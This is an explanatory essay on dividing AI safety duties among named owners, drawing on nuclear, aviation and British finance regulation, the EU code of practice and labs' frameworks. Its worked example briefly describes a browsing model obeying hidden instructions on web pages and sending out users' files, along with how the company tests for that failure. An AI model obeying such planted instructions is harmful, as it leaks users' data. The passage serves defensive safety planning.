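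The survey also gives some evidence on whether having specialists makes other people less attentive. Among those with experience, people at companies with more than 100 employees were among the least familiar with laws and standards for AI. They also knew less about ethical principles, though that difference was not statistically significant. Baldwin and colleagues suggested that large companies might leave such matters to policy teams. But people at companies with five employees or fewer also did badly, and very few companies that small can have a policy team.

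### Who decides

Ali's interviewees thought product managers held much of the power, since they control a product's schedule and can find money for extra tests. But many product managers in the later study did not think ethical decisions were theirs to make. They thought their job was to uphold standards others had set, and that senior managers made the hard choices.

Smith and colleagues ask who is ultimately responsible if engineers leave ethics to product managers and product managers leave it to their bosses. In principle the chief executive is, but she can decide only about problems that reach her. The two studies interviewed different people, so they don't show that everyone in any one company considered someone else responsible.

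The chain can also run between companies. Jack, another interviewee, complained that he could not see inside the AI models he used or tell which values their makers had built into them. A product manager in his position has to trust the lab that made the model, as Peter trusted his colleagues, and has even less chance of finding out what the lab checked.

People who work on responsible AI have proposed quite different remedies. Several of Rakova's interviewees wanted accountability for responsible AI spread across the whole organisation, with every employee understanding the risks. The researchers then presented their early findings at a workshop, where several groups called for the power to veto an AI system regardless of any other consideration. They wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to have this power.

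The two proposals are compatible, since one mainly concerns noticing problems and doing the work, while the other concerns the decision to proceed. But giving many people a veto does not make any one of them responsible for that decision. Each can stop the launch but is not required to, so each can wait for someone else to take the risk of vetoing it.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the industry's main challenge was to build collective responsibility, rather than to work out which single person or team was responsible. They also warned that making product teams responsible without defining roles and aligning incentives would probably reproduce the confusion they had found. Their interviews support the warning better than the conclusion. Peter did nothing because he thought others had already done the work, not because he rejected collective responsibility.

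## How a general duty can be combined with named owners

American nuclear power stations tell every worker that safety is part of the job. They also try to settle in advance who has the authority to make each safety decision. Smith and colleagues warned that product teams would stay confused about AI risks without similarly defined roles.

### Nuclear power stations

American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The first of eight principles in INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture Addendum I* (2009) is that everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety. The next sentence says that plants must define responsibility and authority. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) adds that a plant should keep "single-point accountability" for nuclear safety decisions.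 Musk's slogan is close to the first principle but lacks the requirement to define responsibility and authority.

Other nuclear bodies ask for much the same combination. *Developing Common Safety Culture Principles/Characteristics/Traits*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), presents INPO's wording alongside that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which wants clear accountability for safety as well as safety in all activities. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* puts particular weight on moments when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost.

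INPO gives operators the authority to put a plant in a safe condition whenever they face something unexpected or uncertain, so they don't have to find the right executive first. A rule like this would remove one possible reason for the slow response to an alarm at OpenAI that David Robinson described.

INPO also reverses the usual default by requiring people who want to go ahead with something to show that it is safe, instead of requiring objectors to prove it unsafe. Under this rule, the indecision that let the launch go ahead at the invented four-team company would have delayed it.

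Each rank at a plant has its own version of the general duty. Executives should support workers who stop an activity for safety reasons. Supervisors should reward people who report concerns and consider safety behaviour in performance appraisals. That gives an engineer something to gain by speaking up, and having something to gain made a large difference in the whistleblowing experiments. Plants should also have a confidential channel for raising concerns, and line managers should have no influence over it.

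INPO based these traits on the industry's experience of accidents, not on a comparison of plants with and without them, so they reflect what experienced people recommend. Reactor operators also have an advantage over AI engineers, because they know what a safe condition is. Stopping a training run may be about as clearly safe as shutting down a reactor, but withdrawing a model that hospitals have started to use might itself hurt people.

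### Airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration's safety management rules require American airlines to name an "accountable executive." This person has the final say over the airline's operations, controls the money and staff needed for those operations, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. A safety officer who has to ask someone else for a budget therefore can't hold the role.

The airline has to appoint managers who monitor hazards and report to the executive, and it has to run a confidential reporting system for employees. It also has to state which levels of management may accept a risk. For instance, a junior manager might be allowed to accept a small risk but have to refer a larger one to someone more senior.

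Having such a system on paper is not enough. Boeing had a safety management system when an expert panel reviewed the company for the FAA in 2024, but the panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. It also found that managers could still use pay and layoff rankings to retaliate against the employees who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

### Senior managers in British finance

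The parliamentary commission that criticised the banks' three lines of defence also wanted regulators to be able to hold individual executives to account. The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most regulated financial firms by 2021.

Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms keep a map that shows how the statements fit together. A gap on the map means a duty has no owner. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if she failed to take the steps they could reasonably expect of someone in her position. Ministers had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

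A software launch at TSB, a British bank, shows how this works. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers then couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. Naming an owner hadn't prevented the failure, because he had relied on someone else's assurance, but it let the regulator ask what one person knew and what he should have checked.

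Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* reports that firms told the regulators the regime was broadly effective but parts of it were unnecessarily burdensome. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, the great majority of firms also thought it had improved behaviour. This is fairly weak evidence, because the regulators were asking the people they regulate, and there was no similar group of banks without the regime to compare with.

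The 2026 reforms show which parts of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime the regulators would give up to save money. In April, the Financial Conduct Authority's policy statement *PS26/6* (2026) reduced the paperwork, including the rules on responsibility statements and maps. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposed that regulators decide faster on applications for senior posts. In October, the regulators proposed a larger cut, under which firms would no longer have to certify about 139,000 less senior people as fit for their jobs. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presented this as a way to support growth.

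The FCA expects the October proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53 percent of what the regime costs them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Senior managers would keep their duty of responsibility, but for some senior posts firms would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people might be appointed, and the FCA accepts that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. It is relying on senior managers' accountability to make up for that, which is a lot to expect when penalties come only after the event.

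When the named owner of a duty leaves, the duty can lapse until someone replaces them. A small British reform addresses this problem, which AI companies also have. According to the law firm HFW (2026), a British firm now has 12 weeks to apply for a replacement's approval, and the replacement can do the job until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers also apply to the stand-in. A similar rule at OpenAI would make clear that Saachi Jain, as temporary head of safety, had the full duty from her first day.

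### Evidence from 708 workplaces

The largest study of whether assigning responsibility works better than training everyone is from outside the safety field. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) examined what American employers did to get more women and Black people into management. They combined federal records on the managers at 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had started its diversity programmes, so they could compare a workplace before and after it started one.

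Some employers tried to increase diversity among managers by changing managers' attitudes through training and evaluations, which had the least effect. Others offered mentoring and networking, which had modest effects. Another group made somebody responsible, by writing a plan with goals, hiring diversity staff or setting up a committee, and this led to the broadest gains. Training, evaluations, mentoring and networking also worked better at workplaces that had made someone responsible.

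That last finding matters most for AI companies. Like diversity training, telling every engineer that safety is her job reaches everyone without giving anyone a specific task. The study suggests the message may do more good when someone is responsible for following up on it.

The comparison doesn't support much more than that. An employer can count its managers every year, whereas a lab may never learn how many disasters it avoided. Employers also chose their own programmes. Comparing a workplace with its own past removes permanent differences between employers, but a new chief executive who cared about diversity might have appointed a diversity officer and promoted more women anyway. The study also counted committees as a form of "responsibility", so it doesn't show that one owner does better than six people with a clear task. General Motors' committees failed, but they don't seem to have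 had to produce a result that anyone counted.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in telling AI companies how to divide these duties. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies can comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements since August 2026.

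Signatories promise to define responsibilities at every level of the company. The Commission will presume that they have done so if they assign four roles in this way:

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Owning the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with parts passed down to their managers |
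| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assuring the board that the measures are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The code reflects both the critics' and the defenders' views. The head of research owns the risks that research creates and can't leave them to a safety department. But another executive, with no product to ship, must monitor her. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

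OpenAI signed the code. Its July 2026 reorganisation fits the second row well, because Mia Glaese runs both research and safety. She could not also fill the third row, so OpenAI would need another executive for that or would have to show that it complies with the law in another way.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed the whole code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these roles. Musk dismissed safety departments about six months later. An executive can monitor risk without running a department, so this doesn't directly contradict xAI's commitment, but it is hard to see from the organisation chart he posted who would have supported such an executive.

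Besides assigning these roles, signatories to the code promise to give the people who hold them suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns.

Another part of the code would have helped the invented company when its product team gave an approved model access to users' documents. Signatories write a report on each model's risks. If they deliberately change the model in a way that seriously undermines the report's conclusions, for example by giving it new tools, they must reassess the risks and update the report before the change reaches the market.

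### California's law and the White House accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves companies more freedom. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for carrying out its procedures, but the law doesn't require a named person or a separate team. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows what a company might publish to meet both California's and the EU's requirements, and includes a part on defining who is responsible for which risks.

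SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on browsing and notices a flaw by chance might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected breach of the law. If her company has told her that safety is everyone's job, she could argue that addressing such risks is part of her work, but a court would have to decide whether that statement is enough. A company could avoid this dispute by writing the duty to report into every contract.

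The heads or other senior executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in Washington in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

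In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to each form an internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

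The accord is a real change for SpaceX, which now owns xAI, because Musk has agreed to the kind of team he said his companies didn't need. The four layers cover doing the safety work, checking it and reporting to the board, but they don't specify who decides whether to release a model. A company could meet every deadline with a team that has no power to delay anything, which is the kind of powerless department Musk himself objected to.

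### Who decides at three labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that covers who makes decisions. They revise these documents often, and the roles below come from the 2025 versions.

| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards, with comments from other experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general powers |
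| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | The chief executive, or someone he designates | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable | A governance body, such as the Responsibility and Safety Council | The framework does not name anyone |

OpenAI assigns responsibility most clearly. One person makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and the advisers can't block him by withholding their recommendation. This makes it easy to know whom to blame, but it also makes the protection depend heavily on one person who has to satisfy investors, unless the board is willing to reverse his decisions.

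Before releasing a model that needs stronger safeguards, Anthropic's two decision-makers must show their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He has the knowledge and standing to stop a model, but he also leads research, so he would fit the EU code's description of a risk owner better than its description of a monitor.

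At Google DeepMind, a council may notice problems that one person would miss, and no executive can approve a model alone. But an outsider can't tell from the framework who would have to explain a bad decision.

### A one-page assignment for the four teams

The invented company needs much less than a framework. It could write the five duties on one page, much like the chart Feigenbaum recommended. It would have to hire only a head of testing, who would report to the chief executive and not to any of the four teams.

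| Duty | Holder | What the holder can and must do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Everyone | File a report in one shared queue, with or without a name. Anyone may pause a test or training run that looks dangerous. |
| Doing the safety work | Head of the tools team, for hidden instructions on web pages | Borrow an engineer from each other team for up to a week. Switch browsing off if the fix is late. |
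| Checking | Head of testing | Read the queue daily and find an owner for each report within two days. Choose the test pages, keep them secret and test the whole product with every feature on. |
| Deciding | Chief executive, or a named deputy when she is away | Sign a written decision with reasons. Without a signature there is no launch. |
| Answering | Chief executive | Explain the decision to the board and to customers. The other holders answer to her for their own parts. |

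Two weeks before the launch, the engineer sees three failures in two hundred runs. She no longer has to judge whether that is noise, because the company has agreed that any run in which the model sends out a user's file is serious. She files a report. The next day the head of testing reproduces the failure and passes the report to the head of the tools team, who can hand it to another team only if that team accepts in writing.

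The tools team spends a week making the model ask before it sends a file anywhere. The head of testing then needs to know how many test pages without a failure would be enough. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of pages, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* pages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent when *n* is 3/*p*. To be reasonably confident that the model fails on fewer than one page in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 test pages without a failure. An automatic test can run that many pages in a few days.

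A model that obeys one in 10,000 such pages would still obey about a hundred if it opened a million. Testing can't show whether that rate is good enough, so the chief executive has to decide whether to accept it, launch without browsing or wait. She gets the test results and any objections on a single page, which she signs as a record of what she knew.

This arrangement would become a bottleneck if the company shipped twenty changes a week. The chief executive could let team heads approve small changes up to a written limit, as airlines do with risks. She would still have to approve any change that gives the model a new tool or new data, because changes that each look harmless can be dangerous together.

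### Owners who cannot stop work

The easiest mistake is to name an owner without giving them the power to act. Many of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed were in this position.

Outsiders and staff can look for signs that a safety owner lacks real power. She may learn the launch date when everyone else does, need the head of product's approval to delay one of his launches, or have to ask the research teams for computing time to run her tests. The best evidence is what happened when a model failed a test or she objected in writing. If the company launched on time in every such case, she has no real power. The number of launches she stopped is less useful, because it would also be low if she had few bad models to stop.

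### Owners kept to take the blame

A company may also want an owner mainly so that someone can resign after a failure. This is worse than having no owner because, as Thompson warned, the resignation can end the search for other causes.

Such an owner often has a grand title and almost no staff. She signs the release form but doesn't attend the meeting that sets the date. After an incident she leaves, nothing else changes, and her successor inherits the staffing requests the company had turned down. Frequent turnover in the role would be another warning sign, although safety staff at AI companies change jobs often, for many reasons.

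British and American rules give named owners some protection from blame for other people's decisions. An American airline's accountable executive has to control its money, and a British senior manager can defend herself by showing that she took reasonable steps. A lab could copy the British rule by recording every request its safety owner makes and who refuses any of them. If the chief executive refused her request for two more weeks of tests, the record would show who was responsible for that decision.

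### Colleagues who stop reporting

Once there is a named owner, other people may assume she already knows about a problem, or may find it unwise to report it to her. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was individually accountable under the new regime, but he still damaged the bank's reporting system in 2016 by trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a senior hire. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018.

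A fall in the number of reports is hard to interpret by itself, since it could mean there are fewer problems. It helps to compare it with the number of flaws that the testers or customers find and nobody had reported:

| | Reports from engineers | Flaws found that nobody had reported |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 60 | 20 |
| Second quarter, if the model has improved | 30 | 10 |
| Second quarter, if engineers have gone quiet | 30 | 35 |

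Other signs are a growing share of anonymous reports, which suggests fear, and engineers who say after an incident that everybody on their floor knew about the problem. Getting no reply would also discourage people from reporting. INPO tells plants to inform workers what happened to their concerns, which takes very little effort.

### Two owners for one decision

Companies sometimes name two owners for safety, but whether two are safer than one depends on how their decisions are combined. Suppose each owner would refuse a dangerous launch 90 percent of the time, independently of the other. If both must approve, the launch is stopped 99 percent of the time. If either can approve, it is stopped only when both refuse, which happens 81 percent of the time. That is worse than having one owner, and a team in a hurry will soon learn which owner is more likely to approve.

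Even the stricter rule, under which either owner can block a launch, can add little protection. If each owner relies on the other and refuses only 70 percent of dangerous launches, at least one will refuse 91 percent of the time, which is hardly better than one careful person. When something goes wrong, each can also say that the other approved the launch.

Sometimes the company has two separate decisions to make. NASA's independent technical authority, for instance, separates control of technical requirements from the management of a project. A lab could let its head of testing decide whether a model has passed and its chief executive decide whether to release a model that has passed. Each decision would have one owner, as long as the chief executive couldn't change the test results.

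A company can easily detect confusion over owners by asking ten people separately who can stop tonight's launch. If they give three different names, or if the two supposed owners name each other, the company has found the problem before an investigator does.
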